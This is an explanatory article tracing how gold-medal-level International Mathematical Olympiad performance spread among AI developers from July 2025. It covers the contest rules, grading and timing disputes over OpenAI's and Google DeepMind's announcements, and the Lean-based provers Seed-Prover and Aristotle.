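# How olympiad-level mathematics spread among AI developers after July 2025

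## The olympiad, the gold medal and the position before July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, first held in Romania in 1959. AI developers have for some years used its problems to test how well their systems reason. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each announced a system that had scored at gold-medal level, which no AI system had done before. Within five months the same level had been claimed for systems from a start-up and two Chinese developers, and for a model that anyone can download. By the IMO of July 2026 it was common. Because the contest has a fixed format and a public date, it gives a fairly clean record of who reached a hard skill and when, and so some evidence of how long a lead in AI capability lasts.

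### The contest and its medals

Each country sends up to six students under twenty, who work alone. According to the IMO, they get six problems over two consecutive days, three a day, with four and a half hours each day. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42.

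Graders award points for proofs. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), an essay that the research institute Epoch AI published just before that year's contest. Each day usually runs from an easier problem to a very hard one, so most contestants fail Problems 3 and 6.

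Contestants receive medals according to their rank. The jury of national team leaders may give medals to at most half of the contestants, unless two thirds of its members vote to exceed that limit. It must award gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold in a typical year. In *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, the mathematician Joseph Myers (2026) describes how the jury has voted since 2015 on charts that show medal numbers but not scores, to make it harder for leaders to vote in their own students' interest.

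The gold threshold, the lowest score that earns a gold medal at a given IMO, thus depends on how well that year's students did on that year's problems. The figures below come from the IMO's *Results* table. The last column shows what a score of 28, equal to four complete solutions, would have earned.

| Year | Gold threshold | Gold medals | Contestants | Medal for 28 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
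| 2021 | 24 | 52 | 619 | Gold |
| 2022 | 34 | 44 | 589 | Bronze |
| 2023 | 32 | 54 | 618 | Silver |
| 2024 | 29 | 58 | 609 | Silver |
| 2025 | 35 | 72 | 630 | Silver |

The 2025 gold threshold was 35 points, as high as any since 1995. Reuters' *Google Gemini, OpenAI Gold Medal in Math Olympiad, Advancing AI* (2025) gave the number of gold medallists as 67, a figure that still circulates, but the official table has 72 and Myers's count agrees with it. The number is large because many students scored exactly 35, the total for five perfect solutions. Scientific American reported that only 26 students did better, so 46 of the 72 must have been exactly on the threshold. The jury could give either 72 golds or 26, when a strict sixth of all medals would have been about 53. An AI system that solved five problems and scored nothing on the sixth would get silver instead of gold if a grader took off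 one point for a gap in one proof.

### Proofs and the programs that write and check them

What contestants write is a natural-language proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a student might write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, add them to get 2(a + b + 1), and stop there. A reader then has to judge whether each step follows. A formal proof puts the argument into a language whose every step a computer program checks. The formal language that matters most in what follows is Lean, in which the same fact looks like this:

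```
example (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := ha.add_odd hb
```

The text before `:=` states the claim, and the text after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact from Lean's library. Lean would reject a proof with a gap. But it cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the exam problem, so if the problem is translated badly, Lean can accept a proof of a different claim.

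Formal proofs and prose proofs each have a drawback as training data. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people have written very little formal mathematics for a model to learn from, while a model trained on prose, which is plentiful, can produce plausible but false steps.

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a proposed proof is correct. Examples include Lean's checker and a second language model that reads a prose proof and identifies errors, such as a missing case x = 0, though a language model can be wrong. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a problem, as opposed to during training. Letting a model work for an hour instead of a minute increases it, as does running a hundred attempts in parallel. A scaffold is a program around a model that makes it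 generate, check and revise answers. It might have the model write ten proofs, criticise each one and revise them, then submit the draft that best withstands criticism, all without changing the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone may download and run, so an outside group can build a scaffold around it or train it further.

### What AI systems could do before July 2025

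The best result before 2025 came from two specialised Google DeepMind systems at the IMO of July 2024. One of them, AlphaProof, worked in Lean and combined a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). A version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, first translated about a million problems from prose into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on every proof that Lean accepted. This loop ran for weeks before the contest and continued during it. The system generated variations on the contest problems, proved those, and learned from them until it could prove the originals, which makes its training hard to separate from its test-time compute.

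AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. It paired a language model, which can propose an extra point or line to draw, with a fast symbolic engine that works out the consequences.

Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five students had solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. AlphaProof did not solve either of the combinatorics problems.

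The systems worked under very different conditions from the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Scientific American reported more than 60 hours for some problems, while students have nine hours for the whole exam. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, graded the solutions with Myers. He said students would have scored higher too with that much time per problem. He also thought the result was well beyond what automatic provers could do before, and he expected the times to fall.

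Epoch AI's essay also criticises AlphaProof's showpiece solution, to Problem 6. A student would prove a series of abstract properties of the function and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case argument, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. The proof is valid and earned its seven points, but Epoch AI doubts that this approach would make much progress on most interesting mathematics. AlphaProof failed the two problems that could not be approached this way.

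General-purpose language models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, did worse. The closest test to the IMO was the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format and comparable difficulty. MathArena, a project that runs models on mathematics contests, gave each model four attempts at each problem and had people grade the output. The best models could solve the two easiest problems but scored next to nothing on the other four. Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning in mathematics that relied heavily on problems with short answers, which a computer can mark, and so did little to teach models to prove things. However, Google had tried a natural-language system on the 2024 IMO problems and called the results promising, and in 2025 it announced that Deep Think, a then-unreleased mode of Gemini, had solved a third USAMO problem.

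On this evidence, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that some general language model would solve three problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for bronze or silver, and a 70% chance that AlphaProof would take gold if Google released a result for it. The gold scores that followed within days came from language models working in prose. Epoch AI had also warned that medals are an unreliable measure because the threshold depends on what humans find hard. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do.

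### Lag and gap

The lag between two developers is the time from the first evidence that the leader has reached a level to the first evidence that the follower has. If one developer shows a gold-level score in July and another shows one in November, the lag is four months. The capability gap is the difference between what the two can do on the same date, and the lag does not measure it. By November the leader may have progressed to research problems that the follower cannot solve, or it may not have improved, in which case the gap has closed. IMO scores are a poor measure of the gap near the top because the maximum score is 42.

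Lags also depend on when developers publish and when the IMO is held. A developer that could have reached gold in September but published in November still has a lag of four months, and there is a new IMO only once a year.

A developer may match a leader's result through parallel development or imitation. In parallel development, several developers reach a level at about the same time without copying the announced result. Imitation means reaching it with the help of a leader's published methods, outputs or example. One form of imitation is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs or judgments of another. When two laboratories announce results within days of each other, the second can hardly have copied the first's announced result. When the announcements are four months apart, the dates alone cannot show whether the second laboratory worked in parallel or imitated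 the first.

### Five questions to ask of a claimed result

After the 2025 contest, the mathematician Terence Tao argued against treating AI capability as a single quantity. He wrote that what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets and with how people report the results. Readers can see much of that variation by asking who graded the result, whether the problems were new to the system, how long it ran, how many attempts it had, and whether anyone supplied the answer.

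vEnhance (2025), who has worked as a coordinator (an official grader), explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* how students' proofs are graded. The organisers fix a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. The team's leaders and the coordinators then assess each script separately and meet to agree on a score, and disputes can go to the jury. In a discussion among Lean users before the 2025 contest (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Myers argued that a proper comparison between AI and human scores needs the same marking schemes, which are not public, and that developers should therefore have arranged for IMO coordinators to mark their output. Former medallists working for a developer can be competent and still be stricter or more lenient than the coordinators. The difference shows most on untidy proofs, where, as *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out, someone has to decide how big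 a gap is and how much credit to deduct for it. With a formal proof, Lean checks the logic, and the remaining question is who wrote the formal statement.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) note in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the IMO's official grading confirmed Google's answers but did not validate the system that produced them. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the organisation could not check how much computation a developer used, whether humans had helped, or whether the result could be reproduced. Readers therefore often have only the developer's word on these points.

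A result is fresh if the system attempted the problems before their solutions were public. Countries must keep their proposed problems secret, and the problems should be new to any competition, so students and machines start on equal terms. Results obtained after the solutions go online are after the fact. A model trained later may have learned from the solutions, and even with an older model, a developer can keep adjusting the scaffold until it succeeds on problems it is known to fail. AlphaGeometry 2's success on 83% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years was after the fact, while its 19-second solution in 2024 was fresh. The 83% figure is still informative, but anyone relying on it needs a further argument that the system did not benefit from the published solutions.

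Gowers thought the extra days of running time in 2024 mattered for the comparison with students. Epoch AI thought them unimportant, because it was more interested in whether a system can solve the problem at all, and engineers can usually speed it up later. The amount of computation matters a good deal for the spread of a capability, though, since few other developers can match a result that takes an enormous amount. Running time is a poor measure of computation, because a developer can keep to four and a half hours and run thousands of processors in parallel.

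Allowing a model several attempts at a problem can raise its score considerably. If a model solves a given problem on 20% of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Scientific American compares the practice to several students working separately and handing in only the best of their papers. Someone or something has to choose the best attempt, which is part of the system's ability if its own verifier does it but human help if the developer's staff do. More attempts don't help when a problem is beyond the model. Epoch AI ran o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, 100 times on one of the combinatorics problems from 2024 and got no solution.

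The last question concerns problems that begin "determine all" or "find the largest". Much of the work in these problems can be discovering what to prove, and a hint removes that work. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* gives the example of Problem 4 of 2025, whose answer involves the number 6, and argues that even including a 6 in the prompt would amount to cheating. Formal systems face a similar problem because a Lean theorem has to state what is to be proved, so whoever translates the problem could write the correct answer into it. In 2024, people at Google DeepMind translated the problems without including the answers. AlphaProof generated candidate answers itself, then tried to prove or disprove each one.

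## The first gold-level announcements: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July 2025, when its researcher Alexander Wei posted on X that an experimental language model had scored 35 points on that year's problems. Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July with the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both systems read the official problem statements, wrote proofs in natural language, solved Problems 1 to 5, and failed Problem 6. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected Wei's thread and most of what the two companies said that week in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025).

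Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that six of the 630 students fully solved Problem 6 and 55 more earned partial credit. About 90% scored zero. OpenAI's model submitted no solution. The mathematician Daniel Litt had asked whether the systems handed in wrong proofs, which he thought mattered for forecasting how useful such models would be in mathematics. Wei answered that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, and that its ability to recognize this had been one of the early signs that excited the team. If this ability holds up, people will spend less time checking wrong proofs.

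The two companies described their test conditions as follows.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | Unreleased general-purpose reasoning model | Unreleased version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
| Running time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools or internet | None | None |
| Attempts per problem | Unknown | Unknown, though the model explores several solutions in parallel |
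| Computation used | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human help | Curated mathematical training data | Curated solutions, and general hints in the instructions |

Both results count as fresh, although only the companies know exactly when their systems ran. It is also unclear how long Gemini took. Luong and Lockhart wrote only that it finished within the 4.5-hour limit, which is the time students get on each of the two days. In a discussion among Lean users that Jiang (2025) opened as *openai claiming gold medal results*, Junyan Xu took this to mean that Gemini had needed one session where OpenAI's model used two. It could equally mean that Gemini kept to the limit on each day's paper.

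### What a rival could have learned

OpenAI described its method only in general terms. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. His colleague Noam Brown said the team had developed techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, and contrasted the IMO with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. An IMO proof runs to pages, and Brown said experts take hours to grade one. Rewarding a model for good proofs requires a substitute for the expert grader, and OpenAI did not describe what it had used.

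Brown said the new model thought for hours, whereas o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, had thought for seconds. Wei measured progress by how long the problems take the best humans, from about six seconds for school arithmetic in the GSM8K benchmark to about 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

OpenAI's largest claim was that its system was general. In a statement reported in Ars Technica's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the company said it had not built the system for mathematics, and that it was the same kind of model it trains for language, coding and science. The team had not planned to try the IMO until it saw promising results in testing. Brown later said that months of work on general reasoning had included collecting high-quality mathematical data and training on it. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement, but it makes the claim of generality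 much less striking.

Commenters in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) argued about how much of the claim still held. One doubted that OpenAI had kept proofs out of its reinforcement learning and reached its score purely by transfer from other tasks. The same commenter objected that proofs are not really hard to verify, since they can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked by a program. Success on proofs would then be weak evidence about tasks that have no such check. Another replied that Brown meant only that proofs are much harder to check than numerical answers. That reading is probably right, and it leaves open whether the techniques carry over to tasks less clearly defined than mathematics.

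Google gave somewhat more detail. According to Luong and Lockhart, Deep Think's "parallel thinking" lets the model explore several solutions at once and combine them before it answers. Google trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques on data for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It also gave the model access to a curated corpus of good solutions and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. "Access" could mean that the model trained on the solutions or that it could consult them as it worked, which would be closer to an open-book exam. Google did not publish the tips, so outsiders cannot judge how general they were. In Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), Thang Luong, who led the project, said the model was very close to the main Gemini model already on offer.

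A rival who read both announcements would have learned that a language model can write gold-level proofs in prose, without Lean, and that reinforcement learning with proofs, long thinking and parallel exploration were roughly where to spend money. A laboratory will fund an approach more readily once it knows that the approach works. But neither company published its training algorithm, data, model size or prompts, so a follower would have had to reinvent nearly everything that makes the approach work.

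Both companies published their proofs. Distillation was not yet possible, because five solutions from each company are far too few to train on and rivals could not generate more while the models were closed to the public. OpenAI's proofs may still have offered clues to how it trained its model. The computer scientist Ernest Davis found that Gemini's proofs could go into a textbook almost unedited, while OpenAI's read like an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Several readers inferred from the clipped, half-grammatical sentences that OpenAI had used a great deal of reinforcement learning, perhaps with a penalty for length. This was a guess, but an informed one, since models trained that way often write like this when they reason.

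Brown saw the two results as a sign of how fast the field was moving. He said Google's approach was a bit different from OpenAI's, which suggested to him that many research directions remained. If he is right, developers that followed did not need either company's method.

### The dispute over grading

IMO coordinators graded the solutions from Google's Gemini using the criteria they apply to students, and IMO president Gregor Dolinar called the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI relied only on three former medallists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on the scores.

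Luong objected that this was not enough for a medal. He argued that outsiders cannot apply the IMO's marking scheme because it is private, and that losing a single point would reduce OpenAI's gold to a silver. Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, reported the objection and also gave a reason to be wary of OpenAI's own figures. In December 2024 the company claimed that its o3 model scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced problems, but Epoch AI later measured about 10%.

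As part of OpenAI's answer, Brown said that the IMO had emailed the company about two months earlier to propose a formal version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and nobody ever offered it a natural-language option. It therefore had no official graders, and Myers thought that none of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed its scripts.

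The missing marking scheme matters only if one of the five proofs has a gap that a coordinator would have penalised, since a complete and correct proof earns seven points under any sensible scheme. OpenAI posted its proofs publicly, so any mathematician could look for gaps, but their style makes this harder. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a Lean users' discussion started by Andy Jiang (2025), one participant could not follow the proofs at all and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Jiang, who had skimmed some of the proofs without checking them, found them quite clear.

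Three weeks before the results, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, had said in the same discussion that he would want a natural-language system to submit one solution to each problem, rather than a hundred from which its developers pick the best, and that he would want coordinators to mark it. Google met the second condition and OpenAI did not. Outsiders could not tell whether either company met the first. Myers had asked for a stricter rule. If a system makes many attempts, the system should choose which ones the coordinators see, and their total length should be what a human contestant might plausibly hand in.

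Buzzard also worried that developers who did badly would keep quiet. Tao made the same point with the example of a team leader who withdraws a failing team before anyone notices that it took part. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methodology the developer had not disclosed before the contest. His objection applies fairly strongly to OpenAI, which announced its attempt only after succeeding. It weakens any estimate of how reliably the model solves these problems more than the claim that it can solve them, because OpenAI would have made the same announcement whether the model scored 35 on every run or on one run in three.

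The difference between 34 and 35 points hardly matters for tracing how the capability spread. If a coordinator had taken off a point, OpenAI could not have claimed gold, but its general language model would still have solved essentially five IMO problems, well beyond what such models had shown that spring. Epoch AI's doubt about whether these five problems were hard enough to be informative applies equally to both companies.

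### The dispute over timing

The quarrel about dates was angrier, and it bears on how to read the two-day gap between the announcements.

According to Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, the companies cooperating with the IMO met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. GDN Online also reported that the IMO asked these companies to publish on 28 July. OpenAI, which was not one of them, posted its result at about 1 a.m. in California (6 p.m. in eastern Australia), after the closing ceremony but before the closing party.

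At that party Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel. He reported, with her consent, that the jury and coordinators generally felt it was "rude and inappropriate" for developers to announce results so close to the contest, when attention should be on the students. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. Myers added that he could not speak for the IMO or its board.

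Brown disputed this, saying that a board member he spoke to before the announcement had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. He said nobody asked for a longer delay. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had not announced on Friday because it respected the board's original request that all laboratories wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. The IMO then gave Google permission to publish on Monday, a week earlier than planned. A rumour that Google had only been waiting for its marketing department turned out to be false, and Willison, who had repeated it as unconfirmed, corrected his post.

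These accounts are mostly compatible. The later date was a rule for companies that had attended the meeting, and OpenAI had not. Someone involved in the arrangements told Samin much the same, saying that OpenAI had in effect chosen not to hear the ground rules by not seeking to cooperate. The accounts still conflict over Samin's earlier, second-hand claim that the organisers had asked OpenAI directly not to announce straight away, which Brown denies. Mowshowitz's conclusion seems fair. He wrote that OpenAI had broken no agreement but had failed to honour the competition properly, and had also given up the chance of independent verification.

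The two-day gap between the announcements therefore reflects the companies' dealings with the IMO, not which of them reached gold level first. Hassabis's remark about Friday implies that Google had its result before OpenAI posted. Both systems worked on the same problems in the same week after months of separate preparation, which makes this a clear case of parallel development. Other cooperating developers had yet to announce their results, and results from ByteDance's and Harmonic's formal systems appeared within days.

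### From announcement to release

In July 2025 nobody outside the two companies could use either model. Google was the first to change that, on 1 August, when it began offering Deep Think in the Gemini app to subscribers of its Ultra plan, who got a fixed number of prompts a day. Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) gives the plan's price as $250 a month.

The product Google sold was weaker than the model that won gold. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes it as a variation of that model. The original takes hours over a hard problem, while the version on sale is faster and reaches bronze level on the 2025 IMO problems. Silver required 28 points that year, so a bronze score is at most 27, at least eight points short of gold. The bronze rating also comes from Google's own evaluation, made after the solutions were public, whereas the gold score was officially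 graded. Logan Kilpatrick of Google first announced the product as the model that had won gold, then posted a correction. Willison preserved both posts.

Google did not say what accounted for the difference between the two versions, but its emphasis on speed suggests that much of it was test-time compute. If so, cost and waiting time, more than any missing research, kept Google from selling gold-level performance in August.

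On the same day, eleven days after announcing its score, Google shared the full gold-medal model with a small group of mathematicians and academics to learn whether it would help their research. Buzzard had already said he expected little. He recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. Jiang replied that a gold medallist available at any hour might still be useful for testing a toy example or settling a self-contained question. Myers saw a further difficulty in that olympiad problems are fully stated, whereas in research the statement to be proved is often vague at first and changes along with the larger argument it serves.

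OpenAI made no comparable release. Wei wrote in his announcement that GPT-5 was coming soon but was a different model, and that the company did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "many months". Brown said that the mathematical data behind the result would go into future models, so customers could expect to benefit from the work before they could buy the model itself. On the day of the announcement, Jiang guessed that consumers would wait one to two years for such capability.

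It is hard to date the end of that wait for either company. The announcements have known dates, but neither company promised a date when its gold-level model would go on sale. Later products also have new names and new training, so one cannot simply look up when the July model became available. Someone has to test the product again, and by then the 2025 problems would already be public. The July 2026 IMO offered new problems, but a product's first success there shows only that it had reached gold level by then. It may have done so months earlier.

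## Machine-checked proofs from ByteDance, Harmonic and Axiom

Two more developers announced results on the 2025 problems within nine days of OpenAI, and both wrote most of their proofs in Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, published its results on 23 July. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for formal mathematics, followed on 28 July.

A complete formal proof settles the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's announcement, because it has no gaps for a coordinator to penalise and anyone who doubts the result can download the file and rerun the check. The proof does not show whether the formal statement matches the exam problem, who found the answer written into that statement, or how long the search ran.

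Staff at each of the two firms translated the problems into Lean by hand, writing their own versions. In *Harmonic*, a discussion among Lean users that Meiburg (2025) opened, Joseph Myers said he had asked before the contest for a common Lean version to make results easier to compare. He believed the IMO was ready to supply one, but the developers wanted the problems only in English. Readers therefore have to compare each firm's statements with the exam paper themselves.

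### How Seed-Prover works

Earlier language models mostly wrote Lean proofs either one step at a time or all at once. Running Lean after each step left little room for planning, while running it only on the finished proof meant that one bad line could invalidate it. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that still writes whole proofs, but first states and proves lemmas (intermediate results) and then derives the theorem from them. A toy example proves 1 + 2 = 3 from the lemmas 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. Lean checks each lemma separately, so a failed attempt can still leave proved lemmas for later attempts to use.

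After a failure, the model receives Lean's error messages, the lemmas proved so far and its own summary of the attempt, and writes a revised proof. ByteDance trained the model by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for skipping the lemmas. The training prompts included a random mix of hints, failed attempts and error messages, so the model learned to use them.

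ByteDance runs the system at three levels of effort:

- **Light.** The system makes 8 to 16 separate attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. This was enough for one problem from the 2022 IMO that had otherwise required 8,192 independent attempts.
- **Medium.** The system also runs the light procedure on each difficult lemma that the main attempt could not prove. A finished proof can exceed 1,000 lines. Problem 5 of 2025 fell at this level.
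- **Heavy.** The system starts by guessing about 5,000 properties that the objects in the problem might have, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each guess. After some days it has several thousand proved facts, and it passes a few hundred of the most promising to the medium procedure. Problems 3 and 4 needed this level.

ByteDance used a separate program, Seed-Geometry, for geometry problems because Lean's library had too little support for geometry. Seed-Geometry has the same two-part design as AlphaGeometry 2, and ByteDance generated 230 million practice problems to train its language model. Once a person had entered Problem 2 in the program's own language, it found a proof within two seconds.

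### Silver by the deadline, five proofs a few days later

The IMO had invited ByteDance to take part and required submissions by 18 July. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research division, reported an IMO-certified score of 30 points after three days of work, enough for a silver medal. The scores by problem were 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0. The two points on Problem 1 were for a correct construction without a full proof. Lean gives no partial credit, so someone had to judge this incomplete solution.

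The search on Problem 1 continued for four more days and ended in a proof of 4,000 lines. By 23 July, ByteDance had proofs of the first five problems, which would have been worth 35 points if all had met the deadline. In its report, Harmonic later credited Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, which is true only if one ignores the deadline. The late proof is also less clearly independent of published solutions than the other four, because OpenAI and Google posted theirs while the search was running, though it had begun before any were public. Nothing suggests that ByteDance used them, but the only account of the extra days is ByteDance's own, which describes them as an extended search.

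Problem 1 is usually one of the easier problems, and the natural-language systems solved it within the exam's time limit. But it was a combinatorics problem, and Seed-Prover was weak in combinatorics. When tested on older IMO problems, it proved 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. Part of the difficulty is that facts that are obvious from a sketch can take many lines to prove in Lean. Harmonic had the same difficulty with Problem 1. A typical human proof uses the fact that a straight line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is awkward to formalise, and Harmonic's system found a more algebraic proof that avoided it.

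### How Aristotle works

Harmonic claimed gold-medal level for its system, Aristotle, based on five formally verified solutions. In its announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, the company emphasised that the proofs had not needed human checking. The method became public in October, when *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) described its three parts.

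The central part of the system builds a Lean proof. At each step, Lean lists the goals still to prove, and a language model suggests a tactic, a short command such as "split this into cases". Running the tactic either proves the current goal or replaces it with new ones. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but if that tactic creates three new goals, the system must prove all three. The search therefore picks the most promising-looking tactic and works first on the hardest goal it creates, so that it can abandon a failing approach early. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal, which lets it discard false ones.

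A second language-model process drafts an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas with short proofs, translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects any that produce errors. The search program tries to prove these lemmas before it attempts the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the second process receives the list of lemmas, marked as proved or unproved, and revises it. A draft can be useful even if it contains mistakes. On Problem 4, one draft confused a sequence that falls at some point with one that keeps falling, and the system corrected the mistake while translating the argument into Lean.

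Harmonic also used a separate solver for geometry, modelled on Google's original AlphaGeometry. For the contest, Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of the planning process in parallel. Between rounds, it retrained the model on its own attempts at the problem it was trying to solve, much as AlphaProof had trained during the 2024 contest.

### Who supplied the answers?

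Contestants had to find an answer in every 2025 problem except the geometry problem, such as the smallest constant for which a statement holds, so the Lean statements had to include the answers. When Harmonic showed its files on a livestream, Myers asked whether the company had given its AI the problems in "easy mode", with the answers included.

Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied the next day. As Meiburg's discussion records, he said that a separate system had proposed each answer and that the Lean prover had received only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. He would not say more about how that system worked. According to the October report, it was a language model with access to basic mathematical programming tools. ByteDance had similarly used its general reasoning model, Seed1.6-Thinking, to suggest candidate answers before people wrote the formal statements.

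If the machines found the answers, each firm's whole system did the mathematical work, and people helped only with translation. This is plausible because language models were already much better at short answers than at proofs. How the firms chose among the candidate answers remains unclear. A person who already knows that the constant in Problem 3 is 4 can discard wrong suggestions and save the prover days of work on a false theorem. AlphaProof tested its own candidate answers in 2024, which left less opportunity for this kind of human selection.

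The mathematician Emily Riehl asked Harmonic whether the separate system had written the full formal statements or only proposed the answers, and how long the whole process had taken. According to the report, people wrote the statements. Nobody from Harmonic answered her second question in that discussion, but the process took at most about two weeks, the time between the exam and the announcement, compared with the nine hours a student gets.

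### How formal were the proofs?

Lean users also found that Harmonic's claim to need no human checking was a little too strong. Its published proofs of Problems 3 and 4 used `native_decide`, a command that compiles a calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and trusts the result. This bypasses the small core of Lean that checks every other step, and the command can be exploited to "prove" false statements. Kim Morrison, one of the users, reviewed each use of the command by hand and thought they were all correct. Myers replied that a proof that needs such a review counts as an informal solution.

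The calculations were trivial. Alex Meiburg, who works at Harmonic, listed them: one checked that 8 is 2 to the third power, and another that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. Achim said the company could switch the command off with little loss of performance. The episode therefore hardly affects the claim that Aristotle solved the problems, but it does show that even specialists can apply different standards when they call a proof "formally verified".

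Geometry is a larger exception. The geometry engines work outside Lean and take some facts, such as which side of a line a point lies on, from a computer-drawn diagram. Their proofs therefore hold for the arrangement in the diagram, and someone still has to show that no other arrangement is possible. Myers counts these as informal solutions too. By his standard, ByteDance had four formal proofs in July, including the late one, and Harmonic had two, for Problems 1 and 5. Kevin Buzzard applies the same rule to Google's 2024 result and tells audiences that AlphaProof solved three problems in Lean, not four.

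### What changed in Seed-Prover 1.5

In December 2025 ByteDance reported a new version, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses tools while it works. It can submit one lemma at a time to Lean, search Lean's library for useful theorems and run short Python programs. The system stores each lemma that Lean accepts, so the model never has to write it again.

The model learned when to use these tools through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 for anything else. ByteDance removed problems that the starting model solved easily and those it could not solve under any prompt. Over more than a thousand training steps, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and the average number of tool calls per problem fell from about 15 to 10.

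ByteDance trained a second model to turn a prose proof into a Lean outline that states each lemma without proving it. ByteDance rewarded the model only if the outline contained at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, a natural-language prover found none of the lemmas false, and a language model rated the outline highly enough. The proving model then works on the lemmas in parallel. If a lemma is too hard, the system writes a prose proof of it and breaks it up in the same way.

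ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that the proving model, without the outlines, used about 0.4 chip-days per problem and solved 359 of 660 problems on PutnamBench, a collection of past problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The July version had solved 331 at medium effort, using 18 chip-days per problem, roughly 45 times as much computation. The full system, with outlines and about 10 chip-days per problem, solved 580.

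PutnamBench tests systems on problems whose solutions have long been public, and some of its problem statements are faulty. In a discussion that Zheng (2025) opened as *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*, Myers wondered whether the problems that still defeated every AI system were mistranslated. Some probably were, since ByteDance's automatic checker had flagged several, though its staff had not reviewed most of them by hand. Other developers later passed ByteDance's score, and by 25 August 2026 the firm Logical Intelligence claimed in *Aleph prover* to have solved all 672 problems in the current version, at an average cost of about $74 each.

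Seed-Prover 1.5 solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO within 16.5 hours. Problem 1 took all of that time, Problem 4 took eight hours, Problem 3 took five and Problem 5 took one, while the geometry engine again solved Problem 2 in seconds. Myers pointed out that three of these times exceed the 4.5 hours that students have for a whole day's paper. The result also came after the competition. The *Seed-Prover 1.5* paper claims that the IMO problems could not have leaked into the model, but outsiders cannot check the training data, and ByteDance had known since July which problem it had found hardest.

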